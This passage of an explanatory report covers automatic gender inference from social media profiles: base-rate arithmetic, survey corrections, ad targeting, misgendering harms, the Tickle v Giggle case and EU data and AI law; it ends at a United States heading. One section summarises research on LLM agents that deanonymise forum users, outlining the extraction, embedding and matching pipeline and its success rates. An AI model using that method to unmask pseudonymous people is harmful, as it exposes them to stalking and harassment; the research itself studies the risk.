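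The clearest loss of accuracy was on the Dutch reviews. Only five of the 18 systems beat a random baseline, which scored 53%, and the best reached 61.80%, while classifiers trained and tested on Dutch tweets have reached about 83%. The reviews differed from the tweets in nearly every way, including the writers (students), the topics and perhaps the amount of text, so nobody can tell which difference lowered accuracy. A classifier is most reliable on users who resemble those it was trained on in age, occupation and interests, and its benchmark score is weak evidence of its accuracy on anyone else.

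### When one group is small

Even if a classifier keeps its accuracy, many of the people it labels "female" can be men when the group has few women. In a forum of 100 women and 900 men, a classifier that is right for 90% of each gender would label 90 women and 90 men "female". Only half of the people with that label would be women, although the classifier would be right about 90% of the forum.

In general, if π is the share of women in the group, $r_w$ the share of women whom the classifier gets right and $r_m$ the share of men whom it gets right, then

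$$P(\text{woman} \mid \text{labelled female}) = \frac{\pi\, r_w}{\pi\, r_w + (1-\pi)(1-r_m)}.$$

The table shows the result for three levels of accuracy, assuming the system is equally accurate for both genders. The lowest level is close to the accuracy of the best English text system at PAN 2018.

| Women in the group | 82% right | 90% right | 98% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
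| 30% | 66% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 34% | 50% | 84% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 33% |

Benchmarks usually contain equal numbers of men and women. In such a group, if a system is equally accurate for both, the share of people labelled female who are women matches its accuracy. That share falls quickly as the proportion of women drops. In a forum where 10% of users are women, a system that is 98% accurate still labels 18 men as female for every 98 women. The label "male" is very reliable in the same forum. Even at 90% accuracy, 810 of every 820 people labelled male are men. The reverse happens in groups with few men, such as many forums for new parents.

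The real figures in such a forum are probably worse, because the calculation assumes that the women there are as easy to recognise as women elsewhere. If they write about the same things as the men there, $r_w$ will fall. If the classifier recognises 50% of the women and 95% of the men, it labels 50 women and 45 men "female". The label is then about as unreliable as before, and the classifier misses half of the women.

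### Acting only on confident guesses

The usual remedy is to ignore uncertain predictions. Suppose that in the same forum, with a strict confidence cut-off, the system labels 60% of the women correctly and 1% incorrectly, and does the same for the men. The "female" label now covers 60 women and 9 men, so it is right 87% of the time instead of 50%. But the system labels only 61% of users instead of all of them, and it finds 60 of the 100 women instead of 90.

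Choosing the cut-off takes some care, because a classifier's probabilities reflect the mix of people in its training data. M3's developers balanced the genders in training, so when M3 gives a 0.9 probability of "female", that means odds of nine to one in a population that is half women. In a forum with 10% women, the odds before looking at the profile are one to nine, and the two cancel out. The true probability is 0.5. To be 90% sure that a user in this forum is a woman, a researcher would have to wait for M3 to return about 0.988. (This takes M3's probabilities at face value. Neural networks are often overconfident, in which case the cut-off has to be higher still.)

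The users a classifier is most confident about also tend to have unusual social circles. Bamman and colleagues compared their text classifier's confidence with the gender of the people each user exchanged messages with. On average, 58% of a woman's contacts were women. The figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose writing the classifier rated most typically female, and 40% for the tenth it rated least so. Men's contacts were 67% male on average, with 78% for the most typically male tenth and 49% for the least. A researcher who kept only the confident predictions would therefore select women with unusually female social circles and men with unusually male ones. A study of how men and women interact online that used this sample would exaggerate the separation between them, even if every label were correct.

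### Counting women without identifying them

Totals are more accurate than individual labels, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose 30% of a group are women, and the classifier is right for 90% of each gender. In every 100 people, it correctly labels 27 of the 30 women and mislabels 7 of the 70 men as women, so it reports 34% women. That total is only four points too high, although about one in five of the people labeled as women are men.

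A researcher who knows the error rates can remove the four points. The share that the classifier reports, *q*, is

$$q = \pi\, r_w + (1-\pi)(1-r_m),$$

and solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - (1 - r_m)}{r_w + r_m - 1} = \frac{0.34 - 0.10}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.30.$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It can't identify which of the people labelled female are women, and it needs an error rate for each gender, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough. In the survey test by Alizadeh and colleagues, for example, OpenAI's o3 was clearly better at recognising men than women.

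The most common reason the correction fails is that the error rates come from a different population. Suppose the classifier scored 90% for both genders on its benchmark, but in this group it correctly labels 80% of the women and 95% of the men. It will label 27.5% of the group as women, and the formula, still using 90%, will change that to 22%, which is further from the true figure of 30%.

The correction also magnifies errors when the classifier is weak. If the classifier is right for only 60% of each gender, the bottom of the fraction is 0.2, so the formula multiplies every error in *q* by five. With a sample of 1,000 people, chance alone typically shifts *q* by about 1.5 points, which becomes 7.5 points after the correction. For this classifier, the formula gives a negative share of women whenever *q* is below 40%. It also doesn't account for non-binary people, whom the classifier labels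 as men or women at rates nobody has measured.

The sound way to measure a classifier's error rates for a group of users is to ask a random sample of them their gender. But a few hundred answers would give a fair estimate of the share of women without a classifier. The classifier is useful when the researcher wants more than the overall share, such as the share of women among those who posted on a certain day, or a comparison of what men and women wrote.

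The errors also distort comparisons between men and women. Suppose that in the group with 30% women, 40% of the women and 20% of the men have posted about some topic. Because some users are mislabeled, 36% of those labeled female and 21% of those labeled male will have posted about it. The measured gap is 15 points instead of 20, so random mistakes make men and women look more alike than they are. If the classifier uses the topic as a clue, the bias can go the other way, since men who post about it are more likely to be labeled female.

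### Correcting unrepresentative samples

M3's developers built it largely to make Twitter samples more like the general population. They used post-stratification, a standard correction that counts each woman more heavily when a sample has too few, and defined groups by age as well as gender. This method requires each group's inclusion probability, the chance that someone in the group uses Twitter. If 2% of women and 4% of men in a country use Twitter, a region with 3,000 female and 8,000 male users should have about 3,000/0.02 = 150,000 women and 8,000/0.04 = 200,000 men.

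Nobody knows the inclusion probabilities in advance, so Wang and colleagues estimated them. For each region *i* of a country they assumed

$$N^i = \sum_{a,g} \frac{M^i(a,g)}{\varphi(a,g)},$$

where $N^i$ is the population according to the census, $M^i(a,g)$ is the number of Twitter users whom M3 assigned to age group *a* and gender *g*, and φ is the inclusion probability. With many regions, a regression can find the values of φ that fit best. The data were 3.2 million users from 30 European countries, and another program had inferred each user's location from the accounts they were connected to.

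The researchers then left out one region at a time and predicted its population from its Twitter users.

| Information used | Average error in a region's population |
|---|---|
| Number of Twitter users only | 88% |
| Split by inferred gender, or by inferred age | about 60% |
| Split by both | 54% |
| Split by both, with the census's own age and gender counts for training | 33% |

The inferred gender clearly helped, and so did the inferred age, although M3 is poor at guessing age, with a macro-F1 of 0.425 on the multilingual test set. Inaccurate ages can still help because the regression uses M3's counts, errors included. If M3 makes the same kinds of mistake everywhere in a country, the estimated φ values account for them. Part of the improvement in the last row has other causes, since that model also uses more census data and works with logarithms.

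An error of 33% is still large, and it rose to 81% when the researchers left out a whole country, leaving the model without information on how popular Twitter was there. Inclusion probabilities estimated in France are therefore not much use in Poland. The census figures were also about five years older than the tweets.

The test measured population size, which the census already gives. The purpose is to correct estimates of things the census doesn't cover, such as opinions. That also requires assuming that people on Twitter think like people of the same age group and gender who aren't on it. A young woman who tweets about politics every day may not think like other young women, and perfect gender labels would not change that.

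An election provides a rare check on the whole procedure. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) used multimodal language models to examine the posts and images of X users and answer polling questions on their behalf, then corrected the sample with a more elaborate form of post-stratification. The last of its five polls before the 2024 US presidential election used 1,054 users. It predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), gave the Republican candidate a 65% chance of winning, and was less biased at state level than most established pollsters. That is impressive for such a small sample, but only seven of the states were widely seen as close, so most of the 50 were easy to predict, and the test covers a single election. It also can't separate the accuracy of the inferred gender from the performance of the rest of the system, and a state-level forecast can be right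 even when many individual users are misclassified.

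## What happens to users when the guess is right or wrong

Platforms infer gender for far more people than any researcher has, mainly to sell advertising. Most of their mistakes lead to nothing worse than an irrelevant advert. The serious harms arise when a label affects who sees a job vacancy, who may join a service or whom a stranger decides to pursue. Several of these harms occur only when the guess is correct.

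### What the platforms do with it

When Twitter introduced gender targeting in 2012, it claimed that its guesses were 90% accurate. According to Boing Boing (2014), the figure applied only to users about whom the system was confident, and Twitter had checked those guesses against a worldwide panel. For everyone else, the company promised that "where we can't predict gender reliably, we don't". The panel could judge only perceived gender, so the 90% shows how often it agreed with the software about the users in the confident group. Twitter did not say what share of accounts was in that group.

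In August 2014 Twitter opened its analytics page to all users, showing them how many of their followers it counted as men and as women. Many women were surprised that 75% to 80% of their followers were listed as men. The article's author saw a split of 81% men and 19% women, and together the two groups included nearly all of his roughly 15,000 followers. Twitter was therefore labelling almost everybody, which seems to conflict with its promise to skip unclear cases.

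Nobody outside Twitter could tell whether the women's figures were wrong, because the company did not answer the author's questions. If half of a woman's followers were women, a system that classified 90% of each gender correctly would still report half, because its errors would cancel out. To report 75% men, it would have to mistake at least half of the women for men, even if it got every man right. That could happen, since the classifier built by Burger and colleagues recognised men mostly by the absence of features typical of women, and a similar system might count a woman who rarely tweets as a man. But the followers may also have been mostly men. About 72% of the Twitter users who gave a first name in one early study were male, although a Pew survey from 2013 found about equal numbers of American men and women on the site.

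Twitter users could at least correct the guess if they knew where to find it. An Inverse article describes a page deep in the account settings that displayed the user's gender and let them change it to male, female or a third option that they typed in themselves. The page listed the article's non-binary writer as female.

Other companies mix declared and inferred gender. Facebook asks for a gender at sign-up, so it has less need to guess. Google uses the gender in a person's account settings if there is one, and otherwise estimates it from activity. In its 2024 US privacy policy, TikTok told users that it infers attributes such as age range and gender from the information it holds about them. Users cannot tell from any of this how often the guesses are wrong.

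### Job adverts

A razor advert shown to the wrong person does little harm. Job adverts matter more, because people can't apply for a vacancy they don't know about.

The campaign group Global Witness bought job adverts on Facebook in several countries without targeting either gender, then used Facebook's statistics to see who received them. Adverts for mechanics went overwhelmingly to men, and adverts for preschool teachers went overwhelmingly to women. After complaints based on these tests, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta's system discriminated by gender when showing job adverts to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion that autumn and called the practice indirect discrimination. Neither body can force Meta to change the system.

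Users in these cases had mostly declared their gender, since Facebook's statistics rely on what users enter in their profiles. But the system that chooses who sees an advert doesn't need that entry. It predicts who is likely to click, and past clicks differ between men and women. If Meta deleted the gender field, much of the skew would probably remain, and it would be harder to detect.

In a 2019 experiment, a team led by researchers at Northeastern University ran Facebook adverts with stereotypically male or female pictures, made almost fully transparent so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Facebook continued to show the "male" pictures to more men and the "female" ones to more women. Its software had, in effect, assigned a gender to each advert before any user had reacted to it.

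The harm in job advertising is well documented, but it is weak evidence against gender inference itself, because neither perfectly accurate labels nor a ban on guessing users' gender would have prevented it.

There is less evidence about ordinary feeds. *Are you a macho man or sexy woman?* (2026), from Malaysia's The Star, presents two young filmmakers' work on how recommendations push different ideals to men and women. A film can illustrate that pattern but can't measure it, and feeds based on viewing time would come to differ between men and women even if the platform didn't know users' gender.

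### Losing a chosen anonymity

Some people deliberately leave their gender off an account, and a 2006 experiment at the University of Maryland shows why a woman might. Researchers put automated accounts into chat rooms under female, male and ambiguous names. Those with female names received about 25 times as many threatening or sexually explicit private messages as the others. Because the accounts were automated, perceived gender alone was enough to attract the abuse.

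That experiment documents the treatment of accounts that look female. A harasser could also easily run a classifier over neutral-looking accounts to find the women. This is a reasonable fear, but the experiment did not measure how often it happens. Classification errors would not protect anyone much. In a forum with few women, many of the accounts singled out would belong to men because of the low base rate, and those men would get the harassing messages too.

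A guess that is correct about a transgender person's past can harm them. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) describes a health service employee in New South Wales who applied for a transfer and had to list previous names, which were recognisably female. The person who requested the names knew the employee and was going to sit on the interview panel, and the employee feared being outed. In September 2026 a tribunal ordered the employer to pay A$35,000 for indirect discrimination. The article's author thinks the ruling was wrong. No software was involved, but a language model that reads ten years of someone's posts may find an old display name just as easily, without the person knowing.

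### One bit out of thirty-three

Gender alone identifies nobody, but it narrows the search. Privacy researchers measure by how much in bits. A fact that is true of a share *p* of the population carries

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits of information, so each bit halves the number of people who could be meant. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 33 bits. Gender supplies about one of them and leaves 4 billion candidates.

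Gender alone carries very little identifying information. The EFF, a digital rights group, estimates that the line of text a web browser sends to every site to identify itself carries about 10.5 bits on average, so only about one in 1,500 other people sends the same line. Peter Eckersley of the EFF wrote that a ZIP code, a birth date or a gender is not enough alone to identify someone, but the three together probably are. Latanya Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* found that the combination was likely to be unique for 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people.

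Knowing someone's gender helps a lot in identifying them when ZIP code and birth date have already narrowed the field to two or three people. In a ZIP code area with 20,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years (about 29,200 days), an average of 0.68 other residents share any given person's birth date, and the chance that nobody does is about 50%. If the searcher also knows the person's gender, the average falls to 0.34 and the chance of a unique match rises to about 71%.

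An inferred gender is worth less than a known one, because it may be wrong. For a classifier that is right with probability *a* for both genders, in a group with equal numbers of each, the information in a guess is

$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits. That gives 0.32 bits at 82% accuracy, 0.53 at 90% and 0.86 at 98%. A searcher who treats the guess as certain also risks something worse than wasted effort, since a wrong guess removes the right person from the list for good.

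The one-bit figure is an average for a balanced population. Gender does more to identify people in a minority, who often have the most to fear from being identified. In a forum where 10% of users are women, learning that someone is a woman gives 3.3 bits and cuts a thousand candidates to a hundred. In a group where 1% are non-binary, learning that someone is non-binary gives 6.6 bits.

ITIF (2011), an American technology think tank, accepted the basic idea behind these sums but complained of misconceptions about it among privacy advocates. Bits add up only when the facts are independent. About 87% of American nurses are women, so for someone already known to be a nurse, "woman" adds 0.2 bits instead of 1. Even 33 bits identify a person only in theory unless the searcher has a list that connects the facts to names.

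### Unmasking accounts in practice

Language models have removed much of that practical obstacle, because they can gather facts from ordinary posts and search the web for the person who fits them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose biographies linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the correct answers were known. They had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names, handles and web addresses, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person for 226 of the 338 users (67%) and a wrong person for 25, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

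They then built a pipeline that can compare whole databases. A language model first extracts details from each account that could help identify the user. The system turns these details into lists of numbers, much like word embeddings, and uses them to find the most similar accounts in the other database. A stronger model compares the accounts on that shortlist and picks a match. Last, the system scores its confidence in the match, so it can withhold the answer unless the score is very high. The table shows the share of users identified by this system and by an older method when 99% of answers had to be right. The older method was adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings.

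| Task | Accounts to choose from | Language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match one person's comments in different film forums on Reddit | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match one person's Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | almost none |

People who post more are easier to identify. In the film forums, when the required share of correct matches was lowered to 90%, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

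These rates are probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. Someone who puts a LinkedIn link in a biography isn't, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are easier to identify than most. For ethical reasons, they did not try to unmask anyone on Hacker News or Reddit who was actually pseudonymous. Their closest test used a public set of interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted, and the agent apparently identified 9 of the 33 scientists they tried. They checked those matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

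The paper does not measure how much gender contributed. The models collected demographic details along with other clues such as jobs, interests and writing style, and the bit arithmetic suggests that gender's share was small. Hiding one's gender would therefore do little to keep an account anonymous if the same account discusses an employer, a city and a hobby. The paper shows that the models can identify people, but the stalking, surveillance of dissidents and tailored fraud it warns of are predictions. The harm to people like the 25 whom the agent named by mistake, who would have to explain that someone else wrote the posts, is also a prediction for now.

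### When the guess is wrong

The only figures here on how often a platform misgenders its own users come from a pilot survey of 109 Twitter users. *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) found that Twitter had misgendered 19% of them, or about 21 people, with a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. Even the low end of that range is above the 10% error rate that Twitter claimed in 2012. However, the two figures measure different things, because the survey relied on users' knowledge of their own gender and Twitter relied on the judgments of a panel of strangers.

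A companion article, *Gendering algorithms in social media* (Fosch Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021), broke the errors down by sexual orientation. Twitter had misgendered 8% of the straight men, 16% of the straight women and 25% of the gay men. A higher error rate for gay men is plausible, because a system that learns from the majority will treat a man who writes about stereotypically female topics as a woman. But the groups within the sample of 109 are so small that a few different answers would change the order, and the article notes that the errors were not apparently correlated with orientation. A much larger follow-up, *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,523 people around the world about their experiences and views of being misgendered by such systems.

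Os Keyes, then at the University of Washington, reviewed research papers on automatic gender recognition in 2018 and found that more than nine in ten treated gender as binary and about seven in ten treated it as something that can't change. Keyes argued that such systems erase transgender people by design, and that better training data would not fix this. The argument is strongest against systems that claim to detect what someone "really" is, and weaker against a tool that openly estimates how strangers will perceive an account.

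Also in 2018, Foad Hamidi, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Stacy Branham interviewed 13 transgender people about automatic gender recognition. The interviewees were overwhelmingly negative, doubting that a machine could judge something so personal and worrying about privacy and the harm of being misgendered by technology. Thirteen interviews can show what people fear and why, but not how often those fears come true. People can immediately correct someone who misgenders them, but an automatic system's wrong label stays in a database where they don't see it, and every service that uses the database repeats the error.

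### Tickle v Giggle

The fullest public record of what happens when a gender check excludes someone comes from an Australian case in which the software accepted a transgender woman but a person later removed her.

Giggle for Girls was a social app for women, founded by Sall Grover. To join, a user gave a phone number and took a selfie. Software from a company called Kairos classified the face, supposedly with 94% accuracy, and let the user in if it looked female. The trial judge, Justice Bromwich, accepted Grover's evidence that she had deliberately set the software below its maximum reliability so that poor photographs would not keep women out. This meant more men would get in, so Grover and two helpers looked through the accepted selfies and blocked anyone who looked male to them.

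Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman whose Queensland birth certificate records her as female, joined the app in February 2021. The software accepted her selfie and she had access for months. In September or early October someone, most probably Grover, blocked her account while going through a backlog of selfies. Grover did not remember doing it. Between 50 and 5,000 people a day were trying to join, which would explain the delay. Tickle sent several polite emails and received one friendly reply asking for her phone number, but she never got her access back. She complained to the Australian Human Rights Commission that December and later sued.

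In August 2024 Bromwich found that requiring users to look like cisgender women was indirect discrimination, meaning a rule that applies to everyone but disadvantages one group. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination because Grover had probably thought the selfie showed a man, without having in mind that Tickle was transgender. He awarded Tickle A$10,000.

Both sides appealed, and on 15 May 2026 three judges of the same court went further. According to the court's summary of *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), blocking Tickle because of how she looked in the selfie was direct discrimination, since the law defines gender identity to include appearance. Refusing to let her back in was a second instance. It did not matter whether Grover knew that Tickle was transgender. Equality Australia, which intervened in the case, adds in its *Giggle v Tickle case summary* (2026) that the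 same protection covers cisgender women who are treated badly because they look masculine. The judges also rejected Giggle's defence that the app was a special measure to promote equality for women, because a measure that helps one protected group does not permit discrimination against another.

The appeal judges doubled the damages to A$20,000. Sprintlaw's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* divides this into A$12,000 for the discrimination and A$8,000 in aggravated damages, which partly reflect how Grover conducted the case and commented on it in public. Losing the app seems to have been the smaller part of the injury, since Tickle had told the trial court that she found few people to talk to there and lost interest.

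On 10 September 2026 the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal, saying there was "no reason to doubt" the lower court's reading of the special-measures provision. Law and Religion Australia, which opposes the outcome, points out that the refusal sets no binding precedent and leaves open the wider question of what "sex" means in the Act. The app has been offline since August 2022.

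The software's decision had favoured Tickle, and the judges ruled only on what people did afterwards. But their reasoning rests on exclusion because of appearance and does not require knowledge or malice, so a company whose software did the excluding could hardly count on a different ruling. The human reviewer, like the software, was guessing gender from a photograph, and nobody had tested her accuracy.

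The trial evidence also covers women whom the software wrongly rejected, who have attracted less attention. They saw a message telling them to try again, and Giggle received no notice of the rejection. Any complaints they emailed arrived among what Grover described as a flood of abuse from men, at times hundreds or thousands of emails. The company often deleted these unread, so it may have missed some of the complaints. The number of women affected is unknown. Darker-skinned women were probably rejected more often, because the August 2018 retest that followed the *Gender Shades* audit found that Kairos mislabelled 22.5% of them. Kairos may have improved by 2021, and Grover's lenient setting would have reduced wrongful rejections.

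### Reasons to infer gender anyway

Gender data also has benefits, because some of the harms above could not be detected without it. Global Witness could show that Facebook's job adverts were skewed only because Facebook reports how many men and women saw each one. Where a platform publishes no such figures, an auditor has to infer gender or abandon the audit. The study of StackOverflow described earlier used inferred gender to look for unequal treatment of women who ask programming questions, and *Gender Shades* needed a gender label for every face to find out whose faces the commercial tools misclassified. Rules that banned all gender inference would stop this work as well as the abuse.

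Most of these uses need only totals. A researcher can count the likely women in a sample, publish the percentage and delete the labels. An advertiser, an app that uses selfies to decide who can join, and a harasser all act on the individual guess. This difference is more useful for telling the uses apart than the classifier's accuracy, which may be the same in every case.

Another defence is that gender is usually public anyway, which is often true. *What are Your Pronouns?*, a study of more than 2 billion tweets, found that a growing number of users declared their pronouns, and most people who post under their own first name reveal their gender without thinking about it. If a user is called Emily and has a clear portrait, a classifier discloses nothing that a visitor to the profile couldn't see.

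The argument fails for the people whom inference affects most, including women who chose a neutral username and transgender people whose old posts contradict their present profile. It also overlooks the effect of automation. Lermen and colleagues stress that their models used the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at far lower cost. A visitor to a forum might notice that one account belongs to a woman, while a model can list every likely woman there. At the prices Pipal and colleagues paid to label Chinese names with two commercial models, sorting a thousand members by name would cost about 35 cents.

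## What the law says about inferred gender

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on guessing a person's gender, but EU law regulates why a company may make the guess, what it must tell the person and what it may do with the result. American rules depend heavily on the state. The running example in this section is an invented company that copies public profiles from a social network, runs the posts and profile pictures through a classifier, and sells advertisers a list in which each handle has an entry such as "female, 0.83".

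### The guess as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A handle, often with a real name beside it, usually makes a user identifiable, so the user's posts are personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data, so the law also covers opinions about people. An inferred gender, such as "female, 0.83", is an opinion of this kind and is therefore personal data, whether or not it is correct.

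The guessing is also profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that simply sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because an evaluation must include some prediction or judgement. A shop that counts its customers by the gender they entered on a form may therefore not be profiling them, but the company in the example is profiling people because it predicts their gender. It is less clear whether a researcher who guesses each user's gender, publishes only the percentage of women and deletes the labels is profiling, because that depends on the purpose of the classification.

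The GDPR has no general exemption for public posts, so a company that infers gender from them needs one of six legal grounds. It can hardly get consent from people it has never contacted. That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires it to show that the processing is necessary for a lawful aim and that users' rights do not outweigh that aim. In 2023 the CJEU held that Meta could not rely on this ground to personalise Facebook adverts without users' consent. A company that users have never heard of presumably has a weaker case. The company must also normally tell people within a month that it holds data on them, and stop using the data for direct marketing if they object.

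However, the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activity. It probably does not cover a man who pastes a stranger's posts into a chatbot to find out whether the writer is a woman, so it does little against the harasser described earlier.

### Does the company need a gender?

Two recent CJEU rulings concern gender directly, although neither involved software that inferred it. In *Mousse*, SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required customers to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse represented 64 people, according to ILGA-Europe's *Joint statement welcoming CJEU judgment to halt unlawful gender title collection*. Harte (2025), in *CJEU decides that a customer's gender identity is not necessary data*, traces the case to a 2021 complaint that the French privacy regulator rejected.

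*GDPR and rail transport* (2025) summarises the CJEU's January 2025 ruling that a customer's title is not objectively indispensable for selling a ticket, particularly when the company wants it to personalise marketing. A railway can use a greeting that suits everyone. Nor can the company rely on "legitimate interests" if it did not tell customers what the interest was, if it could manage without the data, or if customers' rights outweigh that interest, for instance because of a risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

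The ruling is a bad sign for the company in the example. SNCF's customers at least knew that they were giving a title and could choose which one. But the ruling concerned greetings, and a seller of maternity clothes can argue that gender is relevant to its adverts but not to a train journey. *Mousse* does not settle how a court would treat that argument.

### Correcting a wrong guess

The other ruling, *Deldits*, concerned an Iranian refugee in Hungary. According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), he obtained refugee status in 2014 because of his transgender identity, supported by medical certificates stating that he was born female and that his gender identity was male. The authorities nevertheless entered him in the asylum register as female. When he asked for a correction, they refused because he had not proved he had undergone surgery.

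The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR's right to have inaccurate data corrected applies to gender, and that a state may ask for reasonable evidence but not proof of surgery. In the paragraphs quoted in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment*, the judges objected that Hungary appeared to have no legislation requiring such proof, and that demanding it undermined the essence of fundamental rights.

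A man whom a marketing company has listed as "female" can rely on the same right, and the company could hardly demand more proof than a public register may. But under the GDPR, whether data is accurate depends on why the company holds it. The entry is wrong if the column is headed "gender", but if the heading is "likely to respond to adverts for women", the company can reply that it has recorded its prediction correctly. A similar dispute about what an entry records reached Hungary's supreme court after *Deldits*. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, describes a claimant who argued that the population register records "sex", not "sex at birth", and should therefore reflect the gender in which she lives.

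### When gender gives away something else

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to a short list of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health, sex life and sexual orientation. The list does not include gender, but it matters whether an inferred gender can reveal something that is on the list, because a company may generally use listed data only with explicit consent or under another narrow exception.

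Inferred information can count as special category data under an August 2022 CJEU ruling in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the publication of officials' private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Recognizes Inferred Special Categories* describes one official's objection. The court agreed that a partner's name can disclose sexual orientation. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the ruling extends to anything that reveals sensitive facts through comparison or deduction.

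A partner's name reveals someone's orientation only to a reader who also knows that person's gender, which inference can supply. If a company stores "male, 0.95" next to a post that mentions "my husband", it holds enough data to deduce that the user is probably gay or bisexual.

Low accuracy is no defence, because the court held in the 2023 Facebook case that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though it was only probable that the customer would take them. The company's best defence is the exception for information that people have manifestly made public themselves. This exception may cover the man who wrote "my husband", but not a man whose orientation a model inferred from hints.

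The law is less clear for transgender users. If a classifier guesses "male" for someone who has declared herself female, the mismatch may reveal that she is transgender. Article 9 does not mention transgender status, and the court decided *Deldits* on accuracy and correction, without settling whether such data concern health or sex life. The rules may also change, as the European Parliament was still working on a separate proposal to amend data protection law in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

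The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from targeting adverts through profiling based on the kinds of data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. Gender is not on that list, so the rule does not stop platforms from targeting adults by inferred gender.

### The AI Act and faces

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. Article 5 bans the practice when the aim is to infer someone's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. This list is exhaustive and does not include gender. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives estimating age and gender from a face as an example of biometric categorisation, but the ban applies only if the system also infers a listed trait. The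 guidelines list using social network photos to infer sexual orientation for adverts as a prohibited use. A company that uses such photos to label users as female would therefore break the law if it began using them to label users as lesbian.

The Act also has a "high-risk" class of systems, which are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Biometric categorisation is high-risk if it concerns "sensitive or protected" characteristics. Gender appears to fall outside that phrase, even though EU law forbids sex discrimination, because a recital in the Act ties the phrase to Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not list gender. The Commission's draft follows the recital. Two of its examples are cameras that infer the age and gender of foreigners at a border, and software that infers a customer's gender from keystrokes to personalise adverts.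 The Commission puts both outside the high-risk class, but warns that the border system could re-enter it if officials use the results to assess the risk that travellers pose. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reads the draft the same way. The draft is not binding, and a court could disagree.

As a result, the high-risk rules don't require anyone to check a face-based gender classifier for the errors that *Gender Shades* found among darker-skinned women, unless its use makes it high-risk for another reason. For example, the Act lists systems for placing targeted job adverts as high-risk. Providers can sometimes claim an exemption for systems that do minor tasks, but never for systems that profile people, so a recruiter's tool that chose its audience by inferred gender would be high-risk.

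| What the system does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Guesses gender from names, biographies or posts, for adverts | Outside the biometric rules |
| Guesses gender from faces, for adverts | Not high-risk, but users must receive notice |
| Guesses gender from faces, to assess travellers' risk | Possibly high-risk |
| Uses guessed gender to target job adverts | High-risk |
| Guesses sexual orientation from faces | Banned |

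Text falls outside the Act's biometric rules because biometric data must result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's draft counts typing rhythm, which is a movement of the body, but not the content or style of typed text. It also excludes clothes, accessories and social media activity. These rules therefore do not cover a name lookup or a BERT classifier that reads tweets, although the GDPR still applies to both.

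It is harder to determine whether a system uses biometric data when it analyses pictures. A face-based system clearly does. A whole-image network may rely on the face in one picture and on a football pitch in the next, and a vision-language model may answer "female" because of a pink jumper. M3 combines a picture with three pieces of text, so people outside the company, and perhaps those inside it, could not tell which of its labels came from a face.

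### Dates after the 2026 changes

The Article 5 bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few weeks beforehand through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They will now apply to systems in areas such as biometrics, employment and migration from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

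Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system has had to tell the people exposed to it. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that the transition period running to December 2026 does not delay this duty. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives the example of a system that groups visitors by age, and the duty would also apply to one that groups them by gender. People must be notified no later than when they first encounter the system. A shop with a camera can put up a sign, but a company that copies profile pictures from social media never meets the people they belong to, and it is not obvious how it could comply without writing to each of them.

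### United States

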